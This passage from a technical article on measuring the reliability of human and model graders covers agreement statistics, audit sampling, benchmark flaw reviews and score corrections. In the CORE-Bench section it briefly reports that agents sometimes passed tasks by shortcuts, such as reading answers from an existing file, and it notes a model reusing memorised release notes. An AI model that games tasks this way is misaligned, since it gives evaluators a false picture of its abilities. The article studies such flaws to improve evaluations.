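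In a later dataset, from *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters scored summaries of product reviews from 1 to 5. If any two scores differed by two points or more, the raters discussed the summary until all three scores were within one point of each other. Any agreement coefficient calculated after these discussions is partly a result of this rule.

*OpinSummEval* (2023) tried to prevent this by forbidding its annotators to discuss specific scores, "to avoid false agreement", though they could discuss and refine the guidelines between rounds. But they also had to redo every batch with a kappa below 0.61. Some batches will pass a repeated test by luck, so the final kappas may still be somewhat too high.

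Better guidelines can improve agreement between graders. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds. The paper attributes the gain on relevance to fuller guidelines on which product information was important. Agreement on faithfulness was already high in the first round because raters could check claims against the product's data. To measure how much the guidelines themselves helped, an evaluator can give them to new graders who work separately on new outputs.

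Discussion is a good way to produce reference grades. Experts who confer may catch each other's mistakes, and the grade they settle on may well be better than any of the originals. But the evaluator should calculate agreement from the grades the experts gave before conferring, and keep those grades on record afterward.

Even independent agreement is weak evidence of how good the grades are. The crowd workers in SummEval had a kappa of 0.49, higher than the experts' first-round figure, but seem to have been less discerning. One summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency, compared with 5.0 for a well-written summary of the same story. The crowd workers gave the two summaries 2.8 and 3.4. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the difference, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

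### How closely experts and model graders agree

Agreement varies so much between tasks that no single figure is typical. In Tiwari's study, nine people agreed very closely with one another, but the two small model graders agreed only weakly with them. On MT-Bench's chatbot comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human preference about 85% of the time, excluding ties.

Agreement can also be hard to judge when a study doesn't correct it for chance. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts compare a model's deliverable with a person's, scoring 1 if they prefer the model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if they prefer the person's. The study rightly compares its automated grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. It does not correct either figure for chance, on the grounds that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" to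 ordered scores. But weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha exist for such scores. The correction can be large. If two graders never recorded a tie and each preferred the model half the time, 70% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.4.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared model graders with expert grades on four benchmarks. These contained 235 school essays, 48 answers about specialised biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests. Five models graded this material using five methods. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, was the most accurate overall. Breaking the rubric into many weighted criteria consistently did worse.

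The report measures accuracy as the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, expressed as a percentage of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of 10% would be half a point if the percentage refers to the scale's range. The single-prompt graders reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Since the baselines used the same single prompt but ran on other models, such as the small GPT-4.1 nano, this reduction reflects the choice of model more than the method. Differences between models don't distort the comparison of the five methods.

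In a small pilot, three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants with little biology training graded all 48 biology answers. A GPT-4.1 grader came at least as close to the experts' scores as these people did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Three people per task are too few to represent non-expert graders in general. The models are also old, so current model graders may do better.

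Dev and colleagues caution against treating human labels as a gold standard, and their own reference grades show why. For the harmful requests, three people each decided whether a response carried out the harmful behaviour, and the researchers added up the votes to get a score from 0 to 3. They interpret the middle scores as partial compliance. But a 2 could also mean that the model complied fully and one person missed it, or that the three people had different ideas of what counts as compliance. A model grader that correctly gives full compliance a 3 would then differ from the reference grade by one point. For the DNA task, only one of three experts graded each record, so that expert's strictness affects the reference grade and there is no second grade to compare it with.

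### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A model grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, though people sometimes treat agreement among experts as the upper limit. Suppose each expert gives the right verdict on 90% of outputs and their errors are unrelated. Two experts then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of outputs, but a perfect grader would agree with each of them on 90%.

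A model grader can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without having any information that people lack. Suppose 70% of people would pass a borderline output. Two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a grader that always passes the output agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. No grader can exceed 70% on this output, because only 70% of people give the most common verdict.

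A model that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other may be more accurate than an expert, or it may only be good at predicting the majority's grades, including the majority's mistakes. An evaluator can find out which by testing the model on tasks with checkable answers. On other tasks, the evaluator needs reference grades produced more carefully than the original human grades.

### When model graders share their errors

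Take again two graders that are each wrong on 10% of outputs, and let r be the correlation between their errors. They are both wrong on a share of

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

With r = 0, that is 1% of outputs, and with r = 0.4 it is 4.6%. The correlation also changes how often they agree:

| Correlation between errors | The graders agree | A verdict they agree on is wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
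| 0.4 | 89% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the graders agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on become less trustworthy. Someone who saw only the agreement column would probably conclude that the verdicts were becoming more trustworthy.

With more graders, a common formula converts them into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

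where n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders with unrelated errors count as nine. With an average correlation of 0.44, they count as two, which is the number in the title of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Adding graders with the same correlation soon stops helping, since the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At 0.44, even a thousand graders would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

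Hossain and colleagues tested three models from different companies and found that they shared errors, so using graders from several companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Several runs of one model share even more. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, a majority vote over three runs made each grader slightly more accurate. If every error had been a fresh draw of the dice, the vote would have helped much more:

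| Grader | Accuracy, single run | Expected from a vote if errors were unrelated | Actual vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 78.1% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 89.0% | 80.6% |

The expected figures simplify by treating the study's balanced accuracy as the chance of a correct verdict on any item. Qwen3 gained only about an eighth of what it would have gained if its errors had been unrelated. It was also the most self-consistent of the three, so it mostly repeated its errors from one run to the next.

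A panel of model graders can help an evaluator decide which outputs a human expert should check. If the graders disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong or the output is indeterminate, so the evaluator can send it to an expert. When they all agree, an expert still has to check a sample of the outputs to find errors the graders share.

### Splitting the variance in grades

The intraclass correlation treats each numerical score as a sum:

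score = overall average + output's effect + grader's effect + remainder

Suppose the average score is 5, an output usually scores 2 points above average, and a grader is usually 1 point harsher than the others. The expected score is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. If the grader gives the output a 7, the remainder is +1. When many graders have scored the same outputs, the evaluator can calculate the variance of the output differences, the grader differences and the remainders.

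Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the outputs' share of the total variance. Suppose the variance is 0.5 for outputs, 0.1 for graders and 0.4 for the remainder. If a different grader's score is drawn for each output, the reliability of one score is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.50

For the average of three graders' scores, it is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1/3 + 0.4/3) = 0.75

Three scores from one grader would not be as good. The remainder mixes random scatter with each grader's particular reaction to an output, such as a dislike of one writer's jokes, and regrading averages out only the scatter. If 0.25 of the remainder is particular reaction and 0.15 is scatter, three scores from the same grader have a reliability of

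0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.15/3) ≈ 0.56

As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, an evaluator can separate these two parts of the remainder only by collecting repeated scores. Separating them shows whether to pay for more graders or for more runs of the same grader.

A large difference between graders' average scores may do little harm if the scores are used only for ranking. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), a study of machine-written summaries of medical trials, two people graded the factuality of summaries for ten reviews. Their weighted kappa was only 0.04. One scored the systems 1.62 points higher on average, but both ranked the systems in broadly the same order. Either person's scores could help to pick the best system, but neither set of scores could establish that its summaries were accurate enough to use.

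Scatter in individual scores also matters less for ranking whole systems, because each system's average covers many outputs. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier research in which inconsistent human grades left rankings of summarisation systems stable but made rankings of individual summaries unstable. Averaging doesn't help if a grader favours one model's outputs, as in self-preference, because that bias stays the same size however many outputs the grader scores.

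Reliability also can't reveal a mistake that all the graders share, because the calculation counts the mistake's effect as variance between outputs. Suppose every grader scores longer answers too high, and this accounts for 0.2 of the output variance of 0.5. If length is unrelated to quality, only the other 0.3 reflects quality. The average of three graders still has a reliability of 0.75, but quality accounts for only 45% (0.3 ÷ 0.667) of the variance in their average scores.

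## Estimating grading error from a random audit

A random audit can reveal mistakes that all the graders share, as long as the experts who regrade the outputs don't make them too.

### Running the audit

The auditor first decides which grades the audit will cover. In the running example, these are the 1,200 verdicts that one version of a model grader gave to one model's answers under one rubric. The result may not hold for another model's answers, since a grader that catches one model's clumsy mistakes may miss another's subtle ones. The auditor should finalize the list of grades before sampling from it and keep the grades of outputs that look odd or hard to grade, because errors are often most common among them.

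Next, the auditor draws 200 answers with a random number generator. Benchmark questions often come sorted by topic or difficulty, so the first 200 answers may be unlike the rest.

The experts don't see the first verdicts, because knowing that a plausible answer passed may make them look less hard for mistakes in it. Experts who grade against a faulty answer key will also repeat its errors, so at least one of them should work out the answer before looking at the key.

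Two experts might grade each answer separately, with a third settling their disagreements. Using one expert and rechecking only the answers on which the expert and the model grader disagree takes less expert time. This catches cases where the expert wrongly marked the grader's verdict as an error, but it misses cases where both made the same mistake, so the estimated error rate tends to be too low. Rechecking a random sample of the answers on which they agree would show how often they make the same mistake.

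The auditor also needs a rule, made in advance, for answers the experts can't agree on. Suppose they had found 36 errors but could not agree on ten of the other answers. The error rate in the sample would be between 18% (36/200) and 23% (46/200). Publishing that range is better than dropping the ten answers, which are unlikely to be typical.

### The error rate and its margin

The audit found 36 errors in 200 answers, or 18%. A different random draw would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, shows how far off the estimate could reasonably be:

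limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of audited answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.18 and n = 200,

limits = (0.1896 ± 0.0541) ÷ 1.0192 ≈ 0.133 and 0.239

so the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 24%. If many auditors repeated the procedure with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

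A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same result here, 12.7% to 23.3%, but it is unreliable when the sample contains very few errors. If the auditor finds no errors, the margin is zero, even though a sample can't prove that the grader never errs. The same problem arises when a score is 100%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals for scores on a small benchmark, and the interval for an agent that completed all 39 tasks runs from 91% to 100%.

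Rates calculated from only part of the sample are less certain than the overall rate. For example, the false-pass rate of 30% is based on only 80 answers, and its interval runs from about 21% to 41%.

To plan an audit, the auditor can choose a margin and work backwards:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

For a margin of 3 percentage points and an expected error rate of 18%, this gives 3.84 × 0.1476 ÷ 0.0009, or about 630 outputs. The same calculation for other margins shows how quickly precision becomes expensive:

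| Margin | Outputs to audit, very large set | Outputs to audit, set of 1,200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ±10 points | 57 | 55 |
| ±5 points | 227 | 191 |
| ±3 points | 630 | 414 |
| ±1 point | 5,670 | 991 |

If the set is very large, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many outputs. The size of the set hardly matters until the sample covers a large share of it, so 630 outputs are enough for a set of 100,000 or ten million. The smaller numbers in the last column apply only if the auditor wants to know about just those 1,200 grades. An auditor who wants to predict how the grader will do on further answers of the same kind needs the larger numbers.

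The formula requires a guess at the error rate, which a small pilot audit can supply. An auditor with no idea of the rate can use 50%, the worst case, and would need 1,068 outputs for a margin of 3 points.

An audit that finds no errors also has a margin of error. If the true error rate is 3%, the probability of finding no errors in 100 randomly drawn outputs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, so finding none doesn't rule out a rate just under 3%. As a rule of thumb, a sample of n outputs without errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. An auditor who wants to claim a rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 outputs without errors.

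### Finding rare errors

Random samples are inefficient when errors are rare. Suppose a model grader has marked 10,000 outputs in a safety test as harmless, but about 1.5% of them are harmful. Experts who read 400 outputs drawn at random would find only about six of the grader's mistakes.

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the outputs into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. The groups should differ in how common errors are. Here, a second model grader could flag the outputs it finds doubtful, and the experts could read 200 from each group:

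| Group | Outputs | Audited | Harmful outputs found | Estimated harmful outputs in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as doubtful | 500 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 1 | 47.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 41 | 147.5 |

The experts found 41 errors in 400 outputs, but the grader's error rate isn't 41/400, or 10%, because half of the sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of the outputs. The auditor has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all outputs:

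0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.01475

or about 1.5%. An auditor who forgets the weights would overstate the error rate about sevenfold.

The single harmful output in the larger group contributes nearly a third of this estimate. If the experts had found none there, the estimate would have been 1.0%, and if they had found two, it would have been nearly 2%. More than 90% of the estimate's variance comes from the larger group, so reading more of the flagged outputs would hardly improve it. For the most precise estimate, the sample from each group should be proportional to

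group size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the error rate in that group. By this rule, about three quarters of the 400 outputs should have come from the outputs that the second grader did not flag. The auditor may still want a large sample of flagged outputs for another reason, since 40 examples of harmful outputs that got through can show what the grader keeps missing.

### What a targeted audit can show

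In a targeted audit, the auditor checks only the outputs where grading errors seem likely. This is a good way to find and fix errors, but the error rate among the chosen outputs may be far from the rate among the others.

A targeted audit can also make a score less accurate. Suppose the experts in the running example had checked only the 68 answers that the model grader failed. They would have found the 12 false fails and none of the 24 false passes. Correcting those 12 grades would raise the pass rate in the sample from 66% to 72%, although only 60% of the answers deserve to pass.

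SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from the history of real software projects. Each problem has tests hidden from the model, and a solution must pass all of them to count as correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

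They found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) were flawed. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so valid solutions that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

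If the reviewers were right about the 82 problems, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the 362 problems that weren't audited, because OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems for being suspicious. The audit doesn't show that the 362 are sound either, so the total could be anywhere from 16% to 89%.

A model can pass a problem even if its tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case using details it had apparently memorized from the software's release notes. Tests that are too lenient would also be hard to find by looking at problems that models fail, since they let wrong solutions pass. OpenAI could have estimated the number of flawed problems in the whole benchmark by checking a random sample of, say, 100 of the other 362 problems. If five of those had been flawed, the estimate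 for all 362 would be about 18, bringing the total to 100 of 500, or 20%.

After this audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and two separate reviews examined only those. In one, AI agents supervised by a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 tasks were found to be broken (34.1%).

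Tests that check too little account for 5.3 of the 6.7 percentage points between the two reviews. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. A reviewer can often spot an overly strict test by comparing it with the description, but spotting a lenient one requires thinking of a wrong solution that would pass.

The engineers had to form their own judgement before seeing the agents' analysis, which is a useful safeguard. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and anyone who knew that had reason to expect a fault. Mixing in some of the 445 unflagged tasks at random would have hidden which tasks were suspect and shown how many broken tasks the filter had missed. Without such a check, the 30% figure relies on the assumption that the filter missed few broken tasks.

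The 16% and 30% figures aren't enough to conclude that SWE-bench Pro is the worse benchmark. OpenAI selected tasks for review differently for each benchmark, reviewed a larger share of SWE-bench Pro, and counted lenient tests as faults only in SWE-bench Pro.

### Automated searches for flawed questions

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding flawed questions from the pattern of models' right and wrong answers. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so models that do well overall should be more likely to get any given question right. If better models tend to fail a question that weaker ones pass, its answer key may be wrong, and the method flags the question for an expert to review.

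The researchers tried this on nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. An auditor can use this share of flagged questions to estimate how much of the experts' time will be well spent, but can't use it to calculate the share of all questions that are flawed, which could be much lower.

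The method also misses flaws. Other researchers had already identified 88 invalid questions among 997 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and none of the statistical measures found them all. If every model is marked wrong on a question, the results don't vary and no correlation can be calculated, yet this may well happen when the answer key is wrong. The method also assumes that all the questions test a single ability. That may be false, in which case a sound question about an unusual skill can look suspicious.

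In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, tests and answer keys of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate was lowest, at 13.2%, for mathematics and highest, at 42.2%, for safety benchmarks, which often rely on model graders and rubrics.

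To check the tool, Wang and colleagues compared its findings on three benchmarks with faults that other people had identified independently. For these tests they used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer, the comparison was with repairs by the benchmark's own maintainers:

| Benchmark | Known faults that the tool found | Share of the tool's findings that matched a known fault |
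|---|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 58% |
| BixBench | 15 of 24 (63%) | 50% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 10 of 12 (83%) | 41% |

The last column understates the tool's accuracy because the lists of known faults are incomplete. When the researchers examined seven more Terminal-Bench tasks in which the tool had reported major faults, they confirmed 8 of its 11 findings.

A rough correction shows how much these errors matter:

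true share ≈ flagged share × share of flags that are right ÷ share of faults found

With the Terminal-Bench figures, 25.7% becomes 0.257 × 0.58 ÷ 0.67, or about 22%. With the ScienceAgentBench figures, it becomes about 13%. If every flag were right but the tool still missed a third of the faults, the true share would be about 39%. These estimates are only illustrative, because the comparisons counted faults instead of flawed tasks and covered just three benchmarks. But they show that the 25.7% is much less certain than a sample of 34,285 tasks would suggest. A larger sample would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the auditor's errors.

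### When the auditors are wrong

Human auditors make mistakes too. Let t be the grader's true error rate on pass-or-fail verdicts and e the auditors' error rate. If their errors are unrelated, the audit will find an error rate of

t × (1 − e) + (1 − t) × e

The first part covers the grader's errors that the auditors recognise. The second covers correct grades that the auditors wrongly count as errors. Solving for t gives

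t = (rate found − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

If the experts in the running example were wrong on 5% of the answers, the grader's true error rate would be (0.18 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or about 14%, instead of 18%.

When grading errors are rare, the auditors' mistakes can outnumber them. If the grader is wrong 1% of the time and the auditors are wrong 2% of the time, the audit would find an error rate of about 3%, and two thirds of those apparent errors would be the auditors' mistakes. Someone has to check each apparent error before counting it.

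The bias goes the other way if the auditors and the grader make the same mistakes. Suppose the experts and the model grader were both wrong about ten of the 164 answers on which they agreed, perhaps because those ten were fluent and confident but incorrect. The true error rate in the sample would then be 46/200, or 23%. The auditor can look for such cases by giving some of the audited answers to a second, independent group of experts, preferably with more time or better tools.

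Careful reviewers can miss many flaws. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts separately review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500. Its later audit found flaws in 82 of the problems that had passed this review. The later reviewers had an advantage, because they knew which problems a strong model kept failing.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level and other very difficult mathematics problems, is an even clearer case. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed it, has published several very different figures for the share of flawed problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample found errors requiring correction in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%. In May 2026, a notice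 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged many more problems. The results of the completed review are in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Date | Share of problems | Faults counted |
|---|---:|---|
| November 2024 | about 5% | "errors requiring correction" |
| October 2025 | 7%, for the original release | fatal ambiguities, and faults in the answer key or the program that checks answers |
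| May 2026 | about a third, before human review | "fatal errors", most of which Epoch AI believed were real |
| June 2026 | 42% | errors that led Epoch AI to correct or remove a problem |

Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which gives the 42% (147 of 350). Epoch AI doesn't define what it counted as an error, so the 2024 and 2026 reviews may have counted different faults. Some of the 135 corrections could be clarifications that wouldn't have changed a grade.

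A broader definition probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though. If more than half of the flags raised in May were right, more than a sixth of the problems had fatal errors, which is over twice the earlier 7%. The harder problems added in 2025, known as Tier 4, don't explain it either, because the 2026 review found errors in 19 of those 50 problems (38%) and in 128 of the other 300 (43%).

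Bad luck in the draw is also an unlikely explanation. The 2024 announcement doesn't give the size of the subsample, but if 42% of the problems had been flawed, the chance of finding at most one flawed problem in a sample of only 20 would have been about 1 in 3,500. The early reviewers therefore probably overlooked many faults. That would not be surprising, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and a reviewer may have no practical way to find a subtle mistake without solving it. Even a random audit can underestimate the error rate if the auditors can't recognise the errors.

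### Faulty keys and mistaken graders

A grade can be wrong because the grader misjudged the output or because the question, answer key or test was faulty. In the second case, the grader may have worked as intended. For example, a program can run its tests correctly and still reject a correct solution because the solution doesn't use the name `get_annotation`.

The two kinds of error need different fixes. A better grader would not correct a wrong answer key, and might do harm by applying it more strictly. METR found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grading required exceeding it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instructions got worse grades than models that ignored the stated goal.

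In GSM8K, the number of invalid questions depends heavily on which faults an auditor includes. The 88 known invalid questions are 8.8% of the 997 (Truong and colleagues put the rate at about 5%, which doesn't fit their own count). Stanford AI Lab reports on a review of the first 100 questions and their grades on a public leaderboard, which found about 30% of the questions invalid. One question was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and the other 28 or so had grading problems, such as a program that accepted "4" but not "$4.00". The first 100 questions aren't a random sample, so 30% may not hold for the whole set, but an auditor who read only the questions and the answer key would have missed most of these faults.

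Some grades on a flawed question can still be right. If the tests for a programming problem are too strict, they reject some correct solutions, but they also rightly reject solutions that don't work. In SWE-bench Verified, 16% of problems are known to be flawed, but the share of wrong grades is a different number that depends on the model being graded. An auditor has to sample outputs to estimate that share, but should sample questions if the goal is to repair the benchmark.

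Faulty questions can also widen the margin of error. If a key is wrong, every attempt that gives the right answer gets the wrong grade. Suppose the 200 audited answers were five attempts at each of 40 questions, and every error came from a faulty question that affected all five attempts. The audit would then have only 40 independent observations, and an error rate of 18% would have an interval of about 9% to 33% instead of 13% to 24%. The auditor can avoid this wider interval by drawing many questions and only one answer to each. If the sample contains several answers to the same question, the auditor should treat each question, not each answer, as one observation when calculating the interval.

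For each error, the experts should record whether the question, the key, the test or the grader's judgement caused it. This takes little extra time, because they usually have to find the cause to settle the grade.

### Why the CORE-Bench score rose

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, which Anthropic reported in January 2026, combines two changes: the corrected grading and a new scaffold, the software through which the model runs commands and reads files. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's authors, had separated the changes a month earlier in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the same scores:

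| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The new scaffold added 36 points, and the corrected grading added 18. Grading faults therefore account for about a third of the rise.

Kapoor also explains the cause of the rigid grading. The benchmark accepted any answer within a range calculated from three runs of each task. When all three results were identical, the range shrank to a single number, and tiny rounding differences made an answer wrong. Other tasks had vague instructions, and answers based on valid readings were marked wrong. These faults affected eight tasks, which the team regraded as correct. It removed a ninth because the data it needed was no longer online. Eight extra passes would have given 43 of 44, or 98%, but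 the model failed two tasks. Kapoor doesn't explain the difference, though the removed task may previously have counted as a pass.

The split between 36 and 18 points also depends on the order of the changes. Nobody reported how the original CORE-Agent run would have scored under the corrected grading, and some of its 26 failures may have been false fails too. Later results suggest that the scaffold matters less than the first comparison implied. Nadgir and colleagues, including Kapoor, built a corrected version with 39 tasks, on which Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. Opus 4.6 scored higher with CORE-Agent (100%) than with Claude Code (92%). But the corrected version contains ten new tasks and omits some old ones, and the models' reasoning settings differed between the scaffolds, so we can't tell from these results how much of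 the original 36 points was due to grading.

The hand-corrected 95% may be too high, because Kapoor describes regrading answers that had failed but doesn't mention checking the 35 that had passed. Nadgir and colleagues later checked passes as well, using model graders to search the agents' records for signs that an agent hadn't really reproduced a paper's result. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 on which an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file.

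Even this second review was partly targeted. The researchers read the records of all failed tasks, but only those passes that the model graders had flagged. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* acknowledges that the search was "not exhaustive", since somebody has to specify in advance which behaviour to look for. Reading a random sample of the unflagged passes would give an estimate of how many false passes remain.

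## Correcting a reported score with audit results

The CORE-Bench team regraded answers by hand and could correct only the grades it had checked. After a random audit, an evaluator can correct the whole score, including the part based on answers no expert has read. The correction methods differ in precision and in whether they still work on another model's answers.

### How grading errors distort a pass rate

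Some of a grader's passes go to answers that deserve them and the rest go to answers that don't. If "true quality" is the share of answers that deserve a pass, then

raw pass rate = sensitivity × true quality + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true quality)

In the running example, this is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, so the model grader's score is 66% when the true quality is 60%.

The size and direction of the bias depend on how good the graded model is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the grader would report these scores:

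| True quality | Raw pass rate | Bias |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 87% | −8 points |

Grading errors tend to raise the scores of weak models, which have more undeserving answers to pass by mistake, and lower the scores of strong models, which have more deserving answers to fail by mistake. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel at only one level of quality. For a grader that passes 30% of undeserving answers and fails 10% of deserving ones, they cancel when the share of deserving answers is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

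The grader also makes models look more alike than they are. Two models that differ by 10 points in true quality differ by only 6 points in raw score, because each point of quality raises the score by sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.60 points. This number, often written J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes deserving and undeserving answers equally often.

A grader that often agrees with experts can still have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader with an agreement rate of r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. The model grader in the example agrees with the experts on 82% of answers, which by itself would allow a bias of up to 18 points. The grader can be biased in opposite directions for two models, so their order is certain only if their scores are more than 36 points apart.

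### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation above for true quality:

corrected score = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 0.60

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders. The corrected score can fall below 0% or above 100%. If the grader had passed only 25% of the answers, the formula would give −8%, because a grader with a specificity of 0.70 should pass about 30% of answers even when none deserve it. Lee and colleagues replace a negative limit of the confidence interval with 0, but a clearly negative result also suggests that the specificity may be wrong for these answers.

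The evaluator has only estimates of the three numbers in the formula. The raw pass rate comes from the 1,000 unaudited answers, the sensitivity from the 120 audited answers that deserved a pass, and the specificity from the 80 that didn't. To find the variance of the corrected score, Lee and colleagues multiply the variance of each estimate by the square of its effect on the result. An error of one point in the raw pass rate moves the corrected score by 1/J points. An error of one point in the specificity moves it by (1 − θ)/J, and one in the sensitivity by θ/J, where θ is the corrected score. Adding the three parts gives

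variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ J²

where p is the raw pass rate among n unaudited answers, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ answers. In the example,

variance = (0.000224 + 0.000420 + 0.000270) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.00254

The square root of this variance is about 0.050, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9.9 points either way. About three quarters of the variance comes from the audit, so running the model grader on more answers would narrow the margin only a little. Even with an unlimited number of answers, the margin would be 8.6 points. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval for small audits.

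### Correcting by the difference

A simpler correction skips sensitivity and specificity. Subtracting the 6-point bias that the audit found from the grader's pass rate on the unaudited answers gives 66 − 6 = 60%. This is the difference estimator of prediction-powered inference, a set of methods for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Its variance has two parts:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of grade minus reference grade)/m

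= 0.2244/1,000 + 0.1764/200 ≈ 0.00111

where m is the number of audited answers. The 0.1764 is the noise variance from the original audit example. The margin is 6.5 points.

The tuned form of this estimator starts from the experts' grades and uses the model grader's verdicts only to adjust them:

corrected score = experts' pass rate in the audit + λ × (grader's pass rate on unaudited answers − grader's pass rate on audited answers)

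The adjustment allows for luck in drawing the audit sample. If the grader passes more of the unaudited answers than of the audited ones, the audited answers were probably a little worse than average, and the experts' 60% is a little too low. The weight λ controls how far the evaluator trusts that signal. With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the model grader, and with λ = 1 the formula becomes the simple difference. The most precise choice is

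λ = covariance of the two sets of grades ÷ [variance of the grader's verdicts × (1 + m/n)]

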